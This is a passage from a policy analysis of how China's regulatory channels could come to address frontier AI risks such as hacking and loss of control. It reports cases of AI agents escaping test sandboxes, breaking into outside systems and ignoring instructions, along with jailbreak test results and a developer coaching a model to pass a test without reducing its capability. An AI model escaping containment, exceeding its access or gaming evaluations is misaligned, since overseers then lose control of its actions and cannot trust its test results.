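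CAICT's own 2025 tests of fifteen models from three signatories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are better evidence about the models than about the firms' efforts. Besides the two high-risk models, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists nine at medium risk, three at low risk and one as controllable. In a separate test with the payments company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive material in 6% of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and called this a new kind of "content security risk". CAICT was therefore still checking for sensitive content as well as following up the commitments on frontier safety.

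### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Private instruction | A leaked notice, or several firms taking the same step at once | Officials met Z.ai and ByteDance in the summer, but the three firms took three different steps |
| Anticipation of rules | Company papers that cite coming rules, or firms relaxing if the rules prove mild | The timing, and the overlap between Moonshot's filtering and the draft |
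| Foreign customers and sanctions | Contracts that require safety tests, or stronger safeguards on versions sold abroad | American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 weeks earlier |
| Reputation | Cheap steps with a lot of publicity | Z.ai's wait fits well, Moonshot's filtering less so |
| Staff concern | Internal messages, or costly steps that continue after the press loses interest | Z.ai's remark about unexpected growth, and Moonshot's lower score |

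Most of the evidence that would show whether officials privately ordered these steps is inside the companies or the ministries. The lack of public reports of such an order is weak evidence that there was none, since outsiders know about the chip instructions only because people talked to reporters.

Better evidence may appear soon. If Moonshot lists in Hong Kong, it will have to describe the risks to its business in its prospectus, and may say there whether it expects limits on open weights. Z.ai's next strong model will also be a useful test. The draft provides for near-automatic licences for open releases, so if Z.ai was mainly afraid of harsh rules, it now has less reason to wait. If it waits longer, or decides not to publish at all, that would suggest it is worried about the model.

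### How far voluntary practice reaches

Concordia AI evaluates models independently of their developers through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. In August, before Z.ai's announcement, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have changed how the indices are calculated, so the size of the rise is less informative than its direction.

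The steps at Z.ai and Moonshot fit the first-quarter pattern, because both addressed people misusing a model to hack. Only ByteDance's department has the stated job of keeping agents within their limits, and it is less than two months old. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability, also ran separate tests in which the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Waiting two weeks to publish the weights does not reduce that risk for Z.ai's own engineers, who were using the model before anyone outside the company knew about it.

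## Why the channels have served content control and industrial goals

Firms can abandon safety steps they take voluntarily, so it still matters what the state can make them do through its channels. The table shows who controls each channel, which firms and which stage of a model's life it covers, what officials learn from it, and what a firm risks by refusing.

| Channel | Holder | Firms it reaches | Stage | What officials learn | Penalty |
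|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | CAC | Providers of AI services open to the public | Public launch | Answers to test questions | No launch |
| Party committee | The party organisation above it | Firms with at least three party members | Any, in principle | What members report | Party discipline, for members only |
| Golden share | CAC-linked funds and other state groups | A few subsidiaries of internet companies | Whatever comes before the board | Board papers | A veto over some decisions |
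| Public investment | City and national funds | Firms that want the money | Before training, if the contract says so | What the contract requires | Refused consent or a buyback |
| Purchasing | Public offices | Sellers of AI systems, often not the developer | Installation | What the tender asks for | A lost sale or a contract penalty |
| Subsidies and vouchers | Local governments | Firms that apply | As early as training | Little so far | Loss of the money |
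| Informal guidance | Any regulator | Any firm | Any | What the firm chooses to say | Unstated, but possibly severe |
| Export rules | MOFCOM | Exporters of listed technology | Release of weights, or installation abroad | Recipient, destination and purpose | A refused licence, once the rules take effect |

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these channels has shown officials what a model can do when someone gives it tools and removes its refusals. Officials see the text a model produces or what the firm writes for them.

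The channels differ most in how early they work and how much force they have. The filing can stop a launch, but it comes late. An investor or a party committee could raise a danger before training, but with much less power to enforce a request. Informal guidance can be both early and forceful. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Officials with that much influence could also ask DeepSeek for its test results, but they were concerned with keeping it from losing secrets and staff.

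Each channel mostly serves the goals of whoever controls it. The CAC runs the filing, and it or bodies close to it were behind the main golden shares and the content work of ByteDance's party committee. City funds, tenders and subsidies have mostly built up Chinese industry. A few cases, such as the exam shutdown and the notices about OpenClaw, served neither content control nor industrial goals, so officials can use the channels for other purposes when they care enough. At least five reasons could explain why they have seldom done so for frontier risk.

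### Mandate: what each agency answers for

The CAC began as an office for managing what people read online. The State Council set up its predecessor in May 2011 inside the party's External Propaganda Office, which used a different name as a government body. The predecessor's announced job was to clean up the internet and manage online news and other content, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). In 2022 the CAC's website still introduced its director first as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department and third as head of the CAC.

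The CAC's AI rules grew out of its work on online content. Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* traces the security assessment for chatbots back to 2017 rules on new technology in online news. The requirement that chatbots file if they can influence public opinion or mobilise society uses wording from a 2018 rule for internet services in general. The CAC therefore already had a procedure it could adapt when ChatGPT appeared, but no agency had a similar one for models that can hack.

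This explains the form of the filing test well, but it explains the limits of the CAC's role less well, because the agency has often gone beyond content. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi had raised $4.4 billion in New York. Existing rules did not appear to cover a foreign share sale, so eight days later the CAC published a draft that extended them. It eventually fined Didi $1.2 billion. In 2025 it told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering an Nvidia chip. Framework 2.0, which experts wrote under the CAC's guidance, covers the spread of weapons knowledge and AI that becomes self-aware, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

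An agency this willing to expand could have claimed authority over frontier testing too, but it has only published voluntary guidance. If agencies' mandates determine what they regulate, frontier risk should enter binding rules only where it overlaps with an agency's existing work. MOFCOM's draft fits that prediction because it would ban exports of AI that writes malware.

### Measurement: sentences and capabilities

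An official can check a text for forbidden sentences by reading it. Even within content control, the rules that worked best were those officials could easily check. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. But the rules also led platforms to let users turn recommendations off, and anyone can check whether an app has that option.

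Dangerous capabilities are harder to check. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal Qiushi, acknowledges that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict the limits of what advanced agents can do.

But Chinese institutes have measured hacking ability, and their results have not led to a binding test. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT's 2025 tests of fifteen coding models. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm unchanged. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions also built PACEbench, a test in which a model attacks networks of several computers with real defences. None of the seven leading models they tried got past the defences.

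Both tests have limits, and PACEbench's result is already old because models have improved quickly. Still, a regulator could have used either as a starting point. Officials also act on things they haven't defined or measured, such as "cutthroat competition".

The difficulty of measuring loss of control better explains the lack of rules on it, because a tester has to find out what a model would do if it did not detect that it was being tested. If measurement is the main obstacle, binding rules should cover hacking first and loss of control last. The October draft is consistent with this order.

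### Blame: what can end a career

Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion. According to Zhang, those at the top of the bureaucracy evaluate those below, so agencies watch the leadership's priorities closely and adjust their enforcement to match.

The leadership has set numerical targets for the spread of AI. A 2025 State Council plan aims to put a range of AI applications into use across 90% of large parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Liaoning, an old industrial province, has a target of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. These two targets measure adoption and industry size, not safety results such as dangerous models found or attacks prevented.

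Officials pay attention to future harms that could cause unrest. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fear of AI replacing workers has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, in policy documents and apparently among senior officials. The party has also begun to worry about the public's fear. Mass job losses from AI are still partly a forecast, but the government can easily imagine the consequences because it faced street protests in late 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023.

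The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks because it mostly concerns Chinese officials in general rather than the careers of those who regulate AI. The proposed ban on exporting malware-writing AI is also an awkward case because it would mostly protect foreign hospitals and power companies, which Chinese officials aren't responsible for.

Fear of blame also can't explain by itself whether the CAC will be strict or lenient. Fear of a political incident would make it strict, and fear of missing a growth target would make it lenient, so the explanation must also show which fear is stronger. Fear of blame does predict a fast response after a visible accident. Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once an AI danger is obvious, because inaction would damage the regime's legitimacy. She worries that by the time top officials see the danger, the harm may be irreversible.

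### Lenient rules as industrial policy

In the same 2024 article, Zhang argues that China's AI rules are lenient in order to favour growth. Her premise is that a law, besides threatening punishment, shows people what the government wants and helps agencies, courts and companies coordinate. Policy often outweighs the written law in China, and officials have wide discretion, so what a law signals can matter more than its text. On her reading, the Interim Measures of July 2023 signalled to investors and developers that the government wanted AI to grow.

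Her main evidence is how much the CAC's draft of April 2023 changed in three months. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data and their models' output were true and accurate, while the final version calls for appropriate measures. The draft also gave a company three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final version drops this deadline and exempts companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

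This exemption is the main legal reason internal use needs no filing. Requiring a filing would mean taking back a concession that helped developers.

Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The Chinese state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. American limits on chip sales and the economic slump of 2023 made it still less willing to burden developers, and AI had not yet become a serious threat to social stability. Control of information stayed strict, so Zhang calls the approach "bifurcated". She expected it to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but also to raise the risk that rules would come too late to prevent an accident.

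Her argument works well for everything except content. By 2024 officials were sending chatbots back for retraining, and Singer and Sheehan call the technical standards that followed the Interim Measures "highly burdensome". It is also doubtful that the leniency was fully planned. Baidu quietly lobbied for changes to the draft, and scholars published suggestions for softening it. Zhang herself thinks the final text was a compromise between the CAC and other agencies, so it may favour growth simply because the agencies responsible for growth bargained well.

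Content control can also help Chinese firms commercially. By February 2023 officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to Zhang. This kept out both unapproved answers and a foreign competitor. A safety test that delays a Chinese model doesn't protect its maker from foreign competition.

### Tightening and loosening since 2017

Singer and Sheehan see the leniency of 2023 as one phase in a cycle. China's leaders loosen control and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, then tighten control again when they feel strong. Healthy economic growth also makes it easier for the government to restrict companies.

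| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economic growth | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Published a national AI plan, invested heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | 8.4% in 2021 | Ran a campaign against internet platforms and wrote rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022 | Softened the rules on generative AI and gave the state planner a larger role |
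| Since early 2025 | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Fragile | Promoted AI throughout the economy, but also added labelling rules and controls on DeepSeek's staff |

The platform campaign shows how much damage the party-state will accept. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans they fund jointly with banks. The next day Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had to suspend what would have been the largest share offering in history. Draft antitrust guidelines for platforms followed about a week later. Zhang argues that the whole bureaucracy read the two drafts as a sign that the leadership wanted action. Regulators responsible for banking, competition, data and education then took harsh measures of their own. The campaign devastated the private tutoring industry and wiped more than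 $1 trillion off the market value of the big technology firms.

Cost alone therefore doesn't stop Beijing from restricting its own companies. But the AI rules of that period covered which posts algorithms recommend and whether videos are fake. Another period of tightening could pass without any test for hacking, because it would make firms more obedient without giving officials a new idea of what to ask for.

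Four periods are also too few to establish a cycle with much confidence. Until 2025, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which changed policy. They have since diverged, which Singer and Sheehan acknowledge makes Beijing's next steps harder to predict. The events of 2026 loosely fit their account, since Xi's warning about loss of control and the talks on restricting advanced models came after Chinese models had come close to the frontier.

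### Competition: a race with fewer chips

American export controls have limited China's access to the best AI chips since October 2022. They had a modest effect at first, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But by July 2025, Singer and Sheehan thought a shortage of advanced chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. A developer with too few chips can run safety tests only by taking computing power from training or from paying customers. If it is already several months behind its American rivals, it has a further reason not to wait for those tests.

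Rivalry also makes proposals for restraint look like attempts to hold China back. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". In the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts described both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

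Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks mostly concerned Amodei's remarks about China and hardly dealt with slowing down. Chinese technologists and policy specialists were more often sceptical about his motives or about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of the policy community said in conversations that they were increasingly worried about frontier risk and interested in slowing development as one response. Official rejection of an American proposal is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would reject a safety measure of its own.

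In September 2025, the CAC made leading developers give up Nvidia chips they wanted, probably to help Chinese chipmakers. Competition does not explain this well, because if Beijing were only trying to build the best models as fast as possible, it would have let them buy the chips. Beijing seems willing to slow its AI developers for a goal it values enough.

China may also be less focused on reaching the frontier first than the word "race" suggests. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers to compete in other ways as well. A few weeks of testing would put a developer at less of a disadvantage if its customers mainly wanted a cheap and reliable model.

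If competition is the main obstacle, Beijing should become less willing to delay Chinese models when American chip controls tighten and more willing when the gap with the United States narrows.

### Belief: how close the danger seems

Many advisers to the Chinese government have treated loss of control as a distant problem. In November 2025 the think tank CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated loss of control in very advanced AI a "medium-low priority" because it was unlikely in the near term, though the harm would be very severe. CAICT ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, despite considering them much less severe. It still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

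Some outsiders have even doubted that China's leaders and laboratories expected very powerful AI. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts insisted for a long time that China was not "AGI-pilled", which roughly means convinced that AI will soon match humans at most tasks.

Official language has become much stronger since CAICT's ranking. The Qiushi essay of November 2026 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slower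 development.

Stronger language has not led to rules so far. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* reported in August 2024 that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities. More than two years later, no binding rule requires developers to test for loss of control. A leading party journal now describes the danger plainly, so if belief were the main obstacle, such a rule should follow fairly soon.

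Doubt about the risk doesn't explain why the filing has no proper test for hacking either, since Chinese officials clearly think AI-assisted hacking is real. The same Qiushi essay says criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and power systems in several cities around the world.

Hacking is therefore the best case for comparing the five explanations. Chinese institutes can measure the risk at least roughly, and officials believe it is real, so neither difficulty measuring it nor doubt about it is the main reason the filing lacks a test. More likely reasons are the CAC's focus on content, the lack of blame for attacks that haven't happened, and the drawbacks of delay. The public evidence doesn't show clearly how much each one matters, and they probably reinforce each other. All five obstacles apply to loss of control, so officials are likely to require tests for hacking first.

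### What the CAC could reuse

Years of content control may have made regulation of frontier AI easier to build. Singer and Sheehan point out that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created the registration system that the CAC later adapted for generative AI. Regulators also got practice dealing with AI companies and learned which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible.

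The administrative parts of this system would also work well for AI safety. The CAC already keeps a register of services, developers are used to waiting for a decision before launch, and app stores check for filings. The CAC has issued little new binding law on AI since its generative AI rules, but Geopolitechs notes that it keeps its influence through the technical committee TC260. That committee could also write a safety test for frontier models.

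The CAC also has some of the technical staff it would need. In 2018 it took over the national computer emergency response centre from MIIT, according to the US-China Business Council (2021). The centre's specialists presumably know a lot about network attacks, which would help them judge whether a model can carry them out. They would know less about biological weapons, or about testing whether a model hides what it can do.

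The content tests would be of little use for assessing hacking. Specialised CAC teams have audited how often chatbots give suitable answers to politically sensitive questions, but that work does not prepare them to run a hacking test. The CAC can also tolerate some bad answers, which would not be suitable in a hacking test. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators may have relaxed a little because a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

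The CAC's secrecy would make it harder to impose safety practice on AI firms. DigiChina reported in 2022 that the CAC publishes no full description of its structure and, unlike most agencies, no annual budget. It also withheld the full decision in the Didi case, citing national security. Developers can't learn from unpublished decisions, which is also a problem with informal guidance.

Companies have also learned from the filing process to adjust a model's answers until it passes. A developer that prepared for a hacking test in the same way might teach its model to refuse the test questions without reducing its ability to hack. To prevent this, an outside laboratory would have to set the test and keep the tasks secret until testing was finished.

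## What would turn the channels towards frontier risk

Somebody would first have to order such a test. Twice in the past decade, Beijing has made rules for a technology after an event it had not planned for, and both times the event largely determined what the rules covered.

### Gene-edited babies and ChatGPT

On 25 November 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to create babies with edited genes. Its reporter had found documents about the project in a public Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced in online videos that a woman had already given birth to twin girls, whose CCR5 gene he had tried to alter to protect them from HIV. By 29 November the science ministry had ordered a halt to his team's research.

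New law took much longer. Under guidance from 2003, fertility clinics were already not supposed to edit the genes of embryos, but ignoring the guidance was not in itself a crime. So in December 2019 a Shenzhen court jailed He Jiankui for three years for practising medicine illegally. Since 1 March 2021, implanting edited or cloned human embryos has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The health commission published a draft regulation on risky medical technologies within three months of the scandal, but the final version took effect only on 1 May 2026.

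Regulators responded faster to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, the CAC published its draft measures on 11 April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after the launch.

People in China were already discussing loss of control by then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, which covers the middle of 2023, reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had warned of losing control of advanced AI. A Chinese diplomat and the academic adviser Zeng Yi spoke about human control at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. None of this led to a test for loss of control in the measures, which mostly deal with training data, users' rights and what a chatbot may write.

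In both cases officials acted quickly where they already had a procedure. The science ministry could stop a named researcher in four days, and the CAC could adapt its algorithm registry. The new duties narrowly addressed the events that prompted them, and an AI accident would probably lead to a similarly narrow rule. If an AI agent broke into a power company's systems, officials might restrict agents' network access but still not require tests of whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

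### What officials asked of developers in 2026

Officials have said much more about frontier risk since May 2026 than before, but they have asked very little of developers.

| Date | Step | Who took it | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC and other agencies | Get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour (no reported penalty) |
| 13 July | Plan for a safety benchmark | A research centre under MIIT | Nothing, though firms could apply to help build it |
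| 1 September | Warning on loss of control and biology | CAC | Nothing |
| 13 September | Call for a supervision platform and AI laws | Minister of state security | Nothing |
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Nothing |
| 26 September | Incident channel and dialogue with the United States | The two governments | Nothing so far |
| Early November | Plan for standards from development to deployment | The state planner | Nothing until there is a text |

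The May guidelines come closest to an obligation. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Companies have clearer duties under older rules or trade policy. They must file their public chatbots, and since October they have had to register some exports of listed technology.

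A voluntary text can become binding in practice. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law notes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may follow Framework 3.0 when they supervise AI products, although it is not mandatory. The CAC's content test became binding in this way, but so far no agency appears to have made a licence depend on Framework 3.0.

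### An accident in China

Informal guidance would almost certainly be the first channel officials used after an accident. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the CAC could summon the developer that day and get the service switched off.

What happened next would depend partly on how officials classified the accident. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes guidelines for AI emergencies that TC260 issued in September 2025. They divide incidents into three types:

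- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal information, including advice on hacking.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or knocking its service offline.

Officials and companies then assign each incident one of four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The guidelines tell companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators.

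These categories fit a misbehaving agent badly. The examples of cyberattacks are attacks on an AI system, not by one. An agent's break-in at a hospital would still get attention because the harm would be obvious. But a model that copied itself to another server inside its own laboratory without hurting anyone might not count as an incident. Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines, though it thinks the procedures could later be useful for frontier risks.

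The law offers little more. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI that promises better risk monitoring and safety oversight by the state. The article creates no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI.

China has had no publicly known accident of this kind with a frontier model, but a small one might never become known. Outsiders learned about He Jiankui's experiment because he had entered it in a registry and wanted recognition. A laboratory whose model escaped during an internal test would have no registry to enter it in, and would probably want to keep the escape secret.

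The clearest sign of change after an accident would be a published summons criticising a leading developer for its model's actions rather than the text it generated. A new incident category for agents that exceed their instructions would be less dramatic but might last longer.

### A danger shown abroad

Foreign companies have already provided several demonstrations of frontier risk, including Anthropic's Mythos. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Such cases let Chinese officials discuss a danger without admitting that they or a Chinese company had failed to prevent it.

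The CAC used them in this way on 1 September. At a press conference before the national cybersecurity week, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk, the second of which was "extreme loss of control". Wang said several technology giants had recently had incidents in which agents got around their sandboxes, the isolated environments used for testing, and attacked real systems outside. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives Wang's remarks at length.

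The CAC had helped put loss of control into official documents two years earlier. Framework 1.0, issued under its guidance in September 2024, could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Wang's warning was new because it connected the danger to things that had already happened.

Wang's remark on biology was narrower than Concordia AI's headline about the warning, "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", might suggest. In CCTV's version, Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, and that this could lead to research that breaks ethical limits. That could describe another case like He Jiankui's gene-edited babies at least as well as a terrorist attack with a pathogen. The remark appeared under misuse, between harmful online information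 and lost jobs, and Wang did not mention weapons.

Two weeks later, on 14 September, TC260's Framework 3.0 came out at the opening of the cybersecurity week in Jinan. Wen says it focuses more on AI agents and embodied AI, such as robots, because their actions can cause harm outside the computer. It also calls for better management of open-source AI and its supply chain. Wen adds that safety measures should depend on the specific risks that developers find. This principle would be a good basis for testing models before release, but it doesn't specify who looks for the risks.

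On 17 September China News Service reported that the state security ministry had disclosed details of AI that "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum". This was very probably the OpenAI case, since the American evaluator METR had found that supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board.

So far, foreign demonstrations have influenced voluntary standards first and perhaps export rules next. Framework 3.0 was probably due in September anyway, because its two predecessors came out in that month, but its focus on agents fits the summer's events. The October export draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. The commerce ministry began its talks before the July break-in, so Mythos is more likely than the break-in to have influenced those talks.

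Neither step makes a Chinese developer check whether its own model could do what OpenAI's agents did. Reuters reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese regulators did not publicly ask Moonshot about this. The best sign that a foreign demonstration was working would be regulators asking every leading Chinese developer to repeat a test that a foreign model had failed.

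The break-in also gave Chinese developers an argument for openness. Hugging Face said it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful. An official could reasonably conclude from the incident that China should both test its agents more carefully and keep publishing its model weights.

### Chen Yixin's supervision platform

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has made the most specific proposal for an institution. In a magazine that the CAC publishes, he called for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. His proposal might be an attempt to carry out Xi's July speech, in which Xi asked for technological monitoring and early warning but did not assign the job to an agency.

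China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises Chen's reasons, and most of them are not about frontier risk:

- Political: hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which Chen calls a direct threat to "ideological security".
- Espionage: foreign intelligence agencies collect sensitive data with AI, and some Chinese users paste such data into foreign products.
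- Cyber: AI makes it easier to find flaws and write malicious software, which endangers critical infrastructure.
- Strategic: AI is changing warfare, and other countries restrict China's access to technology.

Only the worry about cybersecurity clearly overlaps with frontier risk. Even there, Reuters reports that Chen named two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neither summary mentions a worry that a Chinese model could escape its developer's control.

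A platform designed around Chen's political and espionage worries would monitor social media accounts and data leaving the country, which would not show whether Qwen can attack a power grid. Assessing that would require test results and incident reports from the laboratories, and specialists who could judge them. The ministry's own cyber experts could probably judge the evidence on hacking, but developers and foreign governments would find it hard to learn from such a secretive body.

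The platform also has no published design, budget or date. If it is launched, the information developers must send it will show which of Chen's worries it is meant to address.

### An order from the top

An order from Xi or the Politburo could settle who tests frontier models and who can stop one, which the agencies have left open. It would reach the party committees first, because their members have to study the leadership's instructions. The CAC would probably be the first to enforce it, since it can already refuse a launch.

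The leadership has so far issued warnings but no such order. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements on the danger, including one about keeping AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has an interest in finding such signals. One speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, thought that before Mythos the government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not decided what to think about it. Xi's speech two months later may mean this has begun to change.

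In early November the state planner described more concrete measures. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the government plans safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Officials would review the rules regularly and replace outdated ones. The rules are likely to affect companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. AiSeek is an aggregator that relies partly on Bloomberg, so its details deserve some caution.

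The word "development" could be the most important part of the plan, because the filing doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. A standard that applied during development could require a test before a laboratory's engineers gave a new model access to their code. It could equally require records of training data. There is no text or start date yet.

The plan also mentions monitoring AI's effect on jobs and protecting workers. Officials may find that part more urgent, because unemployment is easier to see than a dangerous capability.

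#### The long wait for an AI law

A general AI law could give an agency authority over frontier models, and Chinese scholars have been drafting one for years. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan are the lead drafters of the two main expert versions. In 2025, they published an article in Science with co-authors including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Concordia AI reports that they praised Chinese rules for focusing on companies that provide services and exempting research and open-source releases. But they also saw a possibility of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggested more caution with frontier models, and wanted Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures.

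People from two leading developers signed this, which is mildly encouraging, but none of it binds their employers, and an expert draft is not a government bill. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the official legislative plans for 2025 suggested no rush to pass an AI law. The revised Cybersecurity Law instead followed a pattern of adding AI clauses to existing laws.

Work on an AI law may have sped up in 2026. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. In October Concordia AI again reported on expert drafts, and the state planner's announcement followed. Research is still a long way from a vote. If the legislature's next annual plan sets a date for an AI law's first reading, that will be much better evidence of progress than another draft by professors.

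A law could also be weaker than today's practice. The drafters want to simplify and harmonise existing rules, and companies would lobby for exemptions, as Baidu did in 2023. The important clauses for frontier risk would be those on research, internal use and open weights, where the present rules exempt developers or leave gaps.

### An agreement with Washington

The American and Chinese governments held official AI talks in May 2024, then none until 2026. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Their teams met in September, alongside trade negotiators, and had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

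After their leaders met in Washington, the Chinese and US governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the summit's results incremental. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

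An incident channel could change what Chinese firms have to do, even though the agreement is between governments. Beijing cannot warn Washington that a Chinese model has escaped unless it knows about the escape, so if it takes the channel seriously, it will need developers to report such incidents quickly. The CAC could start with a letter to the half-dozen leading firms, and TC260 could later add loss of control to its emergency guidelines.

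Australia's experience shows why voluntary reporting may not be enough. Xinhua reported in its review of September's AI news that an OpenAI agent had entered a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June. The Australian government said OpenAI told it about this only in September.

The channel may not work yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Caixin reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for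 November took place. On 24 November a Caixin column still described it as scheduled for that month.

*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, points out that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants China and the United States to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be much more useful for reducing frontier risk, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Beijing is unlikely to accept a duty to delay its models if Washington won't accept one too.

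Distrust of each other's tests is another obstacle. The fifth risk in the CAC's September warning was "technological hegemony". Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports on AI models to smear others' technology. Wang may well have meant the American government's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The two sides could still compare methods without accepting each other's results, and perhaps each could run the same test on its own models.

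A Chinese rule requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents would show that the agreement had changed what firms must do. Naming an agency to respond to messages sent through the channel would be a smaller step, which the two leaders could announce when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Tests that officials could use

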